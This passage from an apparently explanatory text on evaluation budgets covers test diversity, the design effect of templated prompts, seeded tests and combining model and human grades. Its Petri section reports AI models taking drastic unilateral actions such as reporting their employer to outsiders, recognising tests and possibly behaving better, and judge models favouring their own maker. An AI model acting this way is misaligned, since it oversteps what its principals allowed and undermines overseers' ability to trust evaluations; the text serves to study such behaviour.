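Over the first fifth of the tests, the q-gram method was significantly more efficient than random testing on five of the six applications. Over the full eight hours, random testing reached slightly more of the two simplest applications, but the q-gram method reached more of the four more complex ones, significantly so on three. The largest gain was from 76% to 90% of the links between pages. Biagiola and colleagues also report that their method covered four times as many "unique" links (an average of 1.7 versus 0.4), meaning links that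 no other method reached in the same round of runs. The experiment measured coverage, so it doesn't show how many more failures the method would find.

Their simulations suggest that varying the tests is worthwhile when failures are rare. The q-gram method needed 123 tests on average to expose a failure when 1% of inputs failed, compared with 100 for random testing. When 1 in 66,000 failed, it needed about a tenth as many tests as random testing. Biagiola and colleagues suggest drawing few candidates early in a run and more later, after the run has reached the common targets. A team that tracks its discovery rate could start adding candidates when the rate begins to fall.

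#### What counts as different

The overhead is a much smaller problem for a chatbot than for a triangle program, because each test costs so much more. If a distance calculation takes a millionth of a second, 165,000 of them take about 0.17 seconds of computer time, which costs almost nothing compared with the pharmacy team's $0.25 per test. The extra candidates cost more than the calculations. At $0.005 each, ten candidates raise the price of a test from $0.25 to $0.295, so the method is worth using if it makes each test at least 18% more likely to expose a new failure type. For the generated agent task that costs $0.02 to write and $5 to run, the price rises by less than 4%.

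Deciding how to measure distance is harder. Measured by word counts, "my son weighs 40 pounds" and "my 40-pound son" would be different, and a 40-pound child and a 40-kilogram child might be nearly the same. Biagiola and colleagues acknowledge that q-grams capture only differences in form, and that a division by meaning would require human knowledge. Adding more features to the distance measure can also make results worse. In Huang and colleagues' simulations with ten numerical inputs, one version of their method needed significantly more tests than random testing in 14 of 21 settings.

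In *A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs*, Barus, Chen and colleagues (2016) let a tester supply that knowledge once, by listing the features that matter and the possible values of each. For each feature, the program counts the past tests that differ from a candidate test, then adds these counts to get the candidate's score. Suppose the pharmacy team has run 100 questions, 90 in English and 10 in Spanish, 60 about adults and 40 about children. A Spanish question about a child scores 90 + 60 = 150, while an English question about an adult scores 10 + 40 = 50. The program needs only a running total for each value, so choosing the next test takes no longer after 10,000 tests than after ten. This method needed significantly fewer tests than random testing on 10 of 14 programs and did about as well on three others.

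When testing a chatbot, an hour of an expert's time on such a list may be worth more than one extra designed test, because the list guides every test generated afterward.

### Counting near-duplicates

Generators often produce near-duplicates by filling in templates. A template such as "My child weighs [weight]. How much [medicine] can I give?" can yield thousands of prompts, but most of them test the same thing. A team that counts each prompt as independent evidence will be far too confident in its results.

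Suppose a team runs n tests, with m from each template, and the results of two tests from the same template have a correlation of ρ. The effective number of tests is:

effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent tests that would measure the failure rate equally precisely. If the results were independent, the variance of the measured rate would be θ(1 − θ)/n, where θ is the failure rate. But each test shares a template with m − 1 others, and the correlation between them adds (m − 1)ρθ(1 − θ)/n, which makes the variance 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect and allow for it when they interview several people in the same household.

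For 10,000 prompts from 100 templates, with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The prompts carry as much information as about 326 independent ones. Adding more variants hardly helps, but adding templates does:

| Templates | Variants of each | Prompts | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 333 |
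| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,703 |

With 100 templates and this correlation, no number of variants can raise the effective number above 100/0.3, or 333.

If 5% of the 10,000 prompts fail, a team that ignores the templates would report a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 5.4%. The correct interval is about 2.6% to 7.4%. If two chatbots fail on 5% and 6% of the prompts, the team could conclude that one is better when the difference is well within the margin of error.

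The team can estimate ρ from its own results by taking the failing prompts and checking how often another prompt from the same template also fails. If that happens 33.5% of the time and the overall failure rate is 5%, ρ is (0.335 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 0.3. The estimate will be rough if only a few templates produce failures.

A generator that writes freely, without explicit templates, can still repeat itself, as Perez and colleagues' generator did with the word "invisible". The team can group the generated prompts by topic or wording and use the groups in place of templates. If the groups differ in size, the formula is only approximate.

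### People write the seeds, models write the tests

A person can also write seeds, which are templates or looser starting points that a model develops into complete tests. Perez and colleagues used an early version of this for red-teaming in 2022, when a person wrote the short prompt that told the generator what to ask about. Later that year, Perez and a larger group extended the idea in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, using language models to write 154 sets of questions about behaviours such as flattering the user. Human raters agreed with 90–100% of the labels, so most of the questions were usable, but this doesn't show how varied they were.

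Newer tools generate whole conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that looks for behaviour such as deception and sabotage. A person writes a few sentences, called a seed, that describe a situation and what to look for. In one example, a partner in an investment firm asks an AI adviser for recommendations, and a file shows that an update tomorrow will make the adviser favour high-risk investments to earn more fees. A model called the auditor writes the target model's instructions, plays the partner, and invents the files and the results of any tools the target uses. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. Another model, the judge, scores each conversation on 36 scales, and a person reads the conversations that look most interesting.

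Anthropic's related tool, Bloom, takes a description of a single behaviour and generates the situations as well. A person supplies less, but the variety of situations depends more on the model.

Petri's developers found that current models are poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch but good at producing variants of one that a person has described. This suggests paying people for the ideas and using models to produce the variants. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic says that most of the work on new seeds goes into thinking up behaviours and situations. People then draft seeds, drop the redundant ones, try the rest on a few models, read the conversations and revise, so producing a usable seed takes longer than typing it.

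#### How much time it saves

Petri's developers spent more than an afternoon building an experiment from scratch to test whether models rely on their written reasoning. Recreating it with Petri took about 15 minutes. If the afternoon was four hours and labour costs $150 an hour, the cost falls from $600 to $37.50. Petri would probably save less on a new experiment, because the developers had already solved this problem once.

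The time people spend reading conversations also counts toward the testing budget. Petri is meant to reduce that time by directing people to the highest-scoring conversations, which works only if the scores are reasonably accurate.

#### Are the generated tests valid?

A generated conversation can fail as a test in several ways. When Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as the auditor, it confused itself with the target in about 10% of conversations and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. If a team had to discard 10% of its conversations, each usable one would cost 11% more, not counting the work of finding the bad ones.

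Lack of realism is harder to detect. Anthropic found that "curious" appeared 233 times as often in the auditors' messages as in those of real users, and "genuine" 183 times as often. The auditors' messages also contained 5.8 times as many questions on average. A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic's staff rewrote many seeds by hand and added a model that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. With both changes, Claude models said they were being tested a median of 47% less often. The reduction was 22% with the rewritten seeds alone and 37% with the added model alone. The Claude models may still have recognised some tests without saying so.

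Making the tests more realistic also led several targets to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the staff read the conversations, they found that some targets had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it was now less obvious. A lower score could therefore mean that the target was safer or that the test had become too subtle.

#### How reliable are the scores?

When the same judge scored a conversation twice, the correlation between its scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. Differences between judges were more systematic. The model o4-mini tended to give either the lowest or the highest score and underrated worrying conversations. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did.

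Even when several judges agree, or one judge gives the same score twice, people might score the conversation differently. For example, all the judges could miss the same subtle lie. Anthropic recommends reading a representative sample of conversations by hand before relying on the scores. The next section covers correcting for a judge's errors.

Petri's average scores wouldn't give a failure rate for real users even if the judge were accurate. The scores depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly provoke each behaviour, and Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary. It considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models and deciding what to investigate further.

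#### Testing the real product

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. Version 3.0, released at the same time in May 2026, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately and adds a component for more realistic tests (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside actual coding software, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the product's own instructions and tools. The auditor no longer invents those parts, so it has fewer chances to get them wrong. However, the team has less control over the test and has to pay for an isolated environment.

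### How seeds change the budget

Seeding spreads one design cost over many tests. Suppose the pharmacy's expert spends $135 designing a seed, the same as for one of the earlier tests, and each variant costs $0.25. With 35 variants, the average cost is 135/35 + 0.25, or about $4.11 per test. That is about 16 times the price of an ordinary automated test, compared with 600 times for a designed test.

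The average price would keep falling with more variants, but each one would also add less information. For measuring a failure rate, the best number of variants per seed is:

m = √((cost of a seed/cost of a variant) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, this gives √(540 × 0.7/0.3), or about 35 variants per seed. The team's $10,000 then pays for 69 seeds and 2,415 tests, with an effective number of about 216. The same money would buy 66 individual designed tests.

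That calculation assumes the judge reports a failure on 4% of tests, as before. If the expert's seeds are good, the failure rate it reports could be 50%, and checking every report would raise the price of a variant from $0.25 to $2.55. The best number of variants would then fall to 11, and the effective number of tests to about 168. A team that only wants a list of failure types needs to check just one or two reports per seed.

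Variants help with such a list too, because the expert's first wording may fail to expose a real weakness. Trying several wordings makes the weakness more likely to show up, just as rerunning an agent does.

Variants can also show what causes a failure. Petri's developers noticed that some models, acting as employees in a story, tried to report their company to outsiders. They varied one feature of the story at a time, such as whether the company's leaders were involved or whether the company had done anything wrong. Some models still tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the documents described the water as harmless. The models were therefore reacting partly to the story's secretive tone. A team that had seen only the original failure would have tried to fix a different problem.

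Adding new seeds can be better than adding more variants of existing ones, as Petri's figures show. In the first release, five auditors ran each of 111 seeds once, and five judges scored every conversation. This produced 2,775 scores for each target model, but only 555 conversations. In Petri 2.0, two auditors ran each of 181 seeds and three judges scored every conversation, producing 1,086 scores from 362 conversations. If conversations from the same seed have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample sizes would be about 252 and 278. The second design would give slightly more information from about a third fewer conversations, because it has 70 more seeds.

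Suppose a conversation costs $1 and each judgement costs $0.20. The first design would cost $1,110 per target model and the second $579. The extra 70 seeds would cost $9,450 at $135 each, so the savings would cover them after about 18 target models.

The effective number measures only how well the tests cover the kinds of situation that the seeds describe. If the pharmacy's expert never thinks of customers who take two medicines at once, the 2,415 tests will cover them only by accident. The generator also adds patterns of its own, such as always writing in complete sentences. The team can't detect either problem by measuring the correlation between its existing tests, because those tests don't include the missing situations.

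It could instead divide the seeds among several people with different experience, such as a pharmacist, a nurse and someone who answers the chain's phones, and use more than one model to write the variants. Anthropic similarly invites outsiders to contribute seeds to Petri, because a larger and more diverse collection is more likely to uncover unfamiliar failures.

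## Dividing a grading budget between cheap and expensive graders

A generator can write a question for half a cent, but grading the answer costs $5 if a person charges $150 an hour and takes two minutes, so nearly all the money goes on grading. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) also puts a human grade at $5, and a model grade at $0.01 or less. At those prices, grading 10,000 answers costs $50,000 with people and at most $100 with a model.

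The difference matters most to a team that wants to estimate an average score or a failure rate, because every grade affects the result.

Using only the cheap grader is risky because a large sample doesn't remove its bias. *Cost estimates available*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates an assistant that makes things up in 10% of conversations and a model grader that flags only 5%. Grading all 8,150 conversations with the model costs $408 and gives a precise estimate of about 5%, half the true rate.

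### Correcting the cheap average

The two kinds of grade can be combined in four steps:

1. The model grades N answers, and the team takes the average.
2. A person grades n of those answers, picked at random.
3. For each of the n answers, the team subtracts the model's grade from the person's, and it averages these differences.
4. The team adds the average difference to the model's average.

Suppose the bank wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers solve the customer's problem. It has plenty of past conversations, so it pays only for grading. The model grader marks 58% of answers as solving the problem. On the answers that a person also graded, the person's figure is 4 percentage points lower than the model's, so the corrected estimate is 54%.

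Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) connects it to control variates, an older technique that reduces the noise in one measurement by using a second, correlated one. If the person's grades are right and the n answers are a random sample, the corrected estimate is right on average however biased the model is, though a bad model grader makes it less precise.

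The variance of the corrected estimate is about:

A/N + B/n

A is the variance of the model's grades, and B is the variance of the differences between the person's grades and the model's. The standard error is the square root of the total. B is small when the two graders nearly always agree, or when the model is wrong by the same amount every time. In either case, a few human grades are enough to measure the correction.

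### The best split

Let a be the cost of a model grade and b the cost of a human grade. A further dollar spent on model grades reduces the variance by about A/(aN²), and a further dollar spent on human grades reduces it by about B/(bn²). At the best split these are equal, because otherwise the bank could gain by moving a dollar from one to the other. Rearranging gives:

n/N = √((B × a)/(A × b))

The bank has $1,000 and pays $0.01 for a model grade and $5 for a human one. About half the answers solve the problem, so the standard deviation of the grades is about 0.5 and A is 0.25. The two graders disagree on about 9% of answers, which gives the differences a standard deviation of about 0.3 and makes B 0.09. The best ratio is √(0.0009/1.25), or 0.027, which means one human grade for every 37 model grades. The budget pays for about 6,940 model grades and 186 human ones:

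| Model grades | Human grades | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 0.027 |
| 6,940 | 186 | 0.023 |
| 20,000 | 160 | 0.024 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 0.030 |

The bank would need about 480 human grades, costing $2,400, to reach a standard error of 0.023 without model grades. When it uses both, it still spends 93% of its $1,000 budget on human grades. The model grades add a lot of precision, but they are so cheap that the remaining 7% buys enough of them.

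A team can check its split afterward by comparing the expensive grades' share of the variance with their share of the budget. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule, under which the two shares are equal at the best split. In one of its experiments, a small model graded 1,000 answers and a larger one, about 16 times as expensive, graded 50. The larger model's grades took about 44% of the money, but uncertainty in the correction based on them made up about 90% of the variance. Spending more of the budget on the larger model would therefore have made the estimate more precise, although 50 of its grades were enough to rank systems with 94% accuracy.

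The team can improve the correction by multiplying every model grade by a weight, λ, before steps 1 and 3. A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. For the bank, the best weight is about 0.82, which reduces the standard error from 0.0228 to 0.0215. The weight mainly protects against a poor grader, because the team can estimate λ from its own data and give such a grader little weight.

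All this depends on the answers being cheap to produce. If each answer came from an agent run that cost $5, every extra model grade would need another run, bringing its cost to $5.01. A person could grade 100 runs for $1,000, with a standard error of 0.05. The best mixture of human and model grades would reduce that only to about 0.0495.

### Choosing which answers people grade

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive two policies for deciding when to pay for the expensive grader. Under the random policy, every answer has the same chance of getting an expensive grade:

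p = √((a/b) × E/(V − E))

V is the variance of the expensive grades, and E is the average squared difference between the two graders. This formula is slightly more exact than the earlier one because it accounts for the person grading some of the same answers as the model. For the bank, it gives 189 human grades instead of 186.

The formula applies only if E is below b/(a + b) times V. Otherwise, the policy sends every answer to the expensive grader because the cheap one is too inaccurate to be worth using.

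Under the active policy, the chance that an answer goes to the expensive grader is proportional to the square root of the squared error the team expects from the cheap grader on that answer. The expensive grader grades every answer whose expected error is above a threshold. As in importance sampling, the team keeps the estimate unbiased by dividing each correction by the probability of picking that answer.

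Suppose the model misgrades 1% of the bank's answers in the easy half and 17% in the hard half, so its average error rate is still 9%. The active policy sends human graders about four times as many hard answers as easy ones. For the same number of human grades, this reduces the variance due to the correction by 27%. If the model's error rate were 9% in both halves, the two policies would be identical.

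Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both policies on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons. To reach a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive grader alone. On a subset of only the comparisons that were easiest and hardest for the cheap grader, the active policy needed about 50%.

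The expensive grader in that test was a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which judged each comparison ten times. The cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, so the two probably agreed more than a model and a person would. A second dataset used human labels for whether an answer was correct and supported by its source. Both policies improved on human grades alone there too, but the active policy was only slightly better than the random one. It had a clear advantage only on the subset of easy and hard comparisons.

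Angelopoulos and colleagues found that a policy with perfect knowledge of the cheap grader's errors would often have done much better than one that had to estimate them. If the cheap grader is confident in a wrong grade, a person is unlikely to check that answer, and if someone does, the correction gets a very large weight. A team without good evidence about which answers are hard should use the random policy, which still provides most of the savings.

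### Dividing grades among groups

A safer way to use information about difficulty is to sort the answers into groups and sample some groups more heavily. Let pₕ be group h's share of all answers, σₕ the standard deviation of its grades, cₕ the cost of one grade and nₕ the number of grades. The variance of the overall estimate is the sum of pₕ²σₕ²/nₕ over all groups. As before, a further dollar should be worth the same in every group, which gives:

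nₕ proportional to pₕσₕ/√cₕ

When every grade costs the same, this rule is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It assigns more grades to groups that are large or whose grades vary a lot. Because the rule divides by the square root of the cost per grade, a group whose grades cost nine times as much gets a third as many, other things being equal.

Take the pharmacy chatbot, and suppose that 80% of its questions are routine and 20% concern doses. It fails on 4% of the routine questions, which a clerk can grade for $1, and on 20% of the dosing questions, which need a pharmacist at $9. With $1,000, the options are:

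| Rule | Routine | Dosing | Standard error, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 1.76 |
| Share × standard deviation | 179 | 91 | 1.44 |
| Proportional to share | 307 | 77 | 1.28 |
| Share × standard deviation/√cost | 395 | 67 | 1.25 |

Neyman's original rule does worse here than simple proportional sampling because it calls for too many of the pharmacist's expensive grades. The full rule does best, by a small margin.

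*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the standard deviations with a smaller, cheaper model. The small model answers every question ten times, and a question counts as hard if the answers differ in meaning. The method sorts questions into five groups by this measure, estimates each group's standard deviation from how often the small model's answers agree, and picks questions at random within each group. The resulting estimate of the overall score is unbiased even if the small model predicts difficulty poorly.

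On four benchmarks, the method needed 15–28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision, and 22.9% fewer on average. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30. Liu and colleagues also adapted an earlier active method that weights each question individually, but it did no better than random sampling on any of the four benchmarks.

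This kind of grouping has little more to offer. On one benchmark, the method's mean squared error was 83.7% of that of random sampling, while an allocation based on the true standard deviations reached 82.8%. The method also stays fairly close to proportional sampling. It adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, and the original estimate can't exceed 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's, apart from rounding. Grouping saves less than a good cheap grader does, but a team can use both. Liu and colleagues tested only questions with checkable answers, so the savings may differ for open-ended replies.

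### Several model graders, or one grader asked several times

A model grader may give the same answer a different score each time. Saha and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed number of queries among many answers to minimize the largest error in any answer's score. This goal is stricter than estimating the overall average and leads to a different rule. If the variances are known, the next query always goes to the answer with the highest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of its scores and n is the number of queries so far. Each answer therefore receives queries in proportion to its variance rather than its standard deviation.

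If the variances are unknown, their algorithm first queries every answer equally often and then uses cautious estimates of them. They tested it on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses, using two small models as graders. For one grader's helpfulness scores, the largest error after 50,000 queries was 0.265, compared with 0.413 for an even split. With an even split, the error was still 0.291 after 100,000 queries.

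Saha and colleagues conclude that the method saves about half the queries. Their results support this for four of the eight combinations of grader and attribute. In the other four, 100,000 evenly split queries still did better than 50,000 allocated by the algorithm. The initial phase alone took 20,164 queries. When the researchers shortened it to 10,807, the advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 queries.

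*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several graders with different prices. For each answer, it is best to use the single grader with the lowest cost times variance. A grader that costs $0.10 and has a variance of 0.05 (a product of 0.005) is therefore better value than one that costs $0.01 and has a variance of 1 (a product of 0.01). Total squared error is lowest when the number of queries for each answer is proportional to σ/√c, which is the group rule with every answer as its own group.

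Their algorithm also starts by estimating the variances, and in theory, with a large budget, it does nearly as well as it would if given the true variances. It beat an even split on simulated data and on HelpSteer2. But the HelpSteer2 test gave all three graders the same price, so it didn't test the trade-off between price and reliability on real scores.

Both papers assume that a grader's scores are right on average. Repeated queries average out random variation, but they can't correct a grader that consistently overrates long answers. Choosing the grader with the lowest cost times variance could favour one that is consistently wrong. On HelpSteer2, the error of Lee and colleagues' method levelled off above zero. They think this may be because the graders' average scores differ from the consensus scores.

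Cowen-Breen and colleagues' method can use several graders without assuming that they are unbiased, because it corrects them all against a trusted one. For example, a small model might grade everything, a larger model might correct it on a sample, and a person might correct the larger model on a smaller sample. Their algorithm chooses which graders to use and how often. In their experiments, it used mostly cheap graders when the budget was small and added better ones as the budget grew. For a team that can afford some human grades, this is a safer starting point than choosing model graders by their consistency.

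### Where the calculation breaks down

#### Unreliable human grades

The correction moves the estimate towards the average human grade, so it reproduces any mistakes that human graders tend to make. People also grade differently from one another. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions that relies on expert evaluators, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers.

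The standard error of 0.023 doesn't include differences in strictness between graders. If the graders' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.05 and three people share the 186 grades, the true standard error is about 0.037, slightly worse than the 0.035 the bank calculated for human grades alone. With ten people it is about 0.028. The bank should therefore divide the grading among several people, even if one person could do it all, and have two people grade some of the answers to measure how much they disagree.

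#### Unknown variances

The best split depends on A and B, which the team doesn't know until it has some grades from both graders. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated them from the first 200 answers, getting an expensive grade for each. At $5 a grade, that would use up the bank's whole $1,000. They got better results when they took the values from earlier comparisons of other models.

The split doesn't have to be exact. If the bank thought B was 0.18 instead of 0.09, it would buy 190 human grades instead of 186, and the standard error would hardly change. An inaccurate estimate also made little difference in glide's simulation. The first 150 conversations, graded by both the person and the model, had a failure rate of 14.7% instead of 10%. The library still sent 9.3% of the remaining conversations to a person, close to the roughly 8.9% that the true values imply.

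The simulation spent about $6,000 on 575 human grades at $10 each and 4,819 model grades at $0.05 each, and estimated the failure rate at 9.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.3% to 11.3%. glide reports that this estimate is as precise as one from 1,374 human grades, but an interval of that width corresponds to only about 800. Spending the whole budget on human grades would have bought 600. The gain is modest because the simulated grader misses at least half of the failures.

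#### Very rare failures

When failures are rare, even an accurate grader can be wrong at least as often as the chatbot. Suppose the pharmacy's model grader flags 4% of answers, half of them wrongly, and 0.1% of the answers it doesn't flag are failures. Then 2.1% of all answers are failures, and the grader misgrades the same share. By Angelopoulos and colleagues' test, the basic correction with a random sample is no better than human grades alone in this case.

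Sampling the flagged answers more heavily makes the estimate much more precise. With $1,000, the team could buy 10,000 model grades and 180 human grades, 72 of them for flagged answers and 108 for unflagged ones. In theory, the standard error falls from 1.0 percentage point with 200 human grades to about 0.4.

But there is a 90% chance that none of the 108 unflagged answers is a failure. The team would then calculate a standard error of zero for that group, although the grader could be missing failures in up to about 3/108, or 2.8%, of unflagged answers, which would be more failures than it catches. Lowering this limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 human grades of unflagged answers and cost $5,000. A $1,000 budget can't achieve that however the team divides it, because only a person can find the failures the model grader misses.

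#### Systems that change between rounds

A correction measured on one version of a chatbot may be wrong for the next, even if the grader stays the same. Suppose a model grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. When the chatbot fails 20% of the time, the grader flags 16% of all answers correctly and 4% wrongly. The total equals the true failure rate, so the correction is zero. After repairs bring the failure rate down to 5%, the grader flags 8.75% of answers. A team that reused the old correction would estimate a failure rate nearly twice the true one.

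*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's two error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version, the team subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divides by the share of failures the grader catches minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 5%, which is correct. Old human grades can then remain useful, but only while the error rates stay the same. Those rates may change if the new version writes longer answers or fails in subtler ways. Replacing the grader changes them too, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

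The safest approach is to buy a new random sample of human grades for every version, but this can be difficult when the graders are specialists. *EuroExec* notes that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available, unless the organisers repeat the whole study. A team that expects several rounds should therefore reserve its experts' time, and part of its grading budget, before the first round. It can still use the old grades to choose the next split, since a poor split makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.
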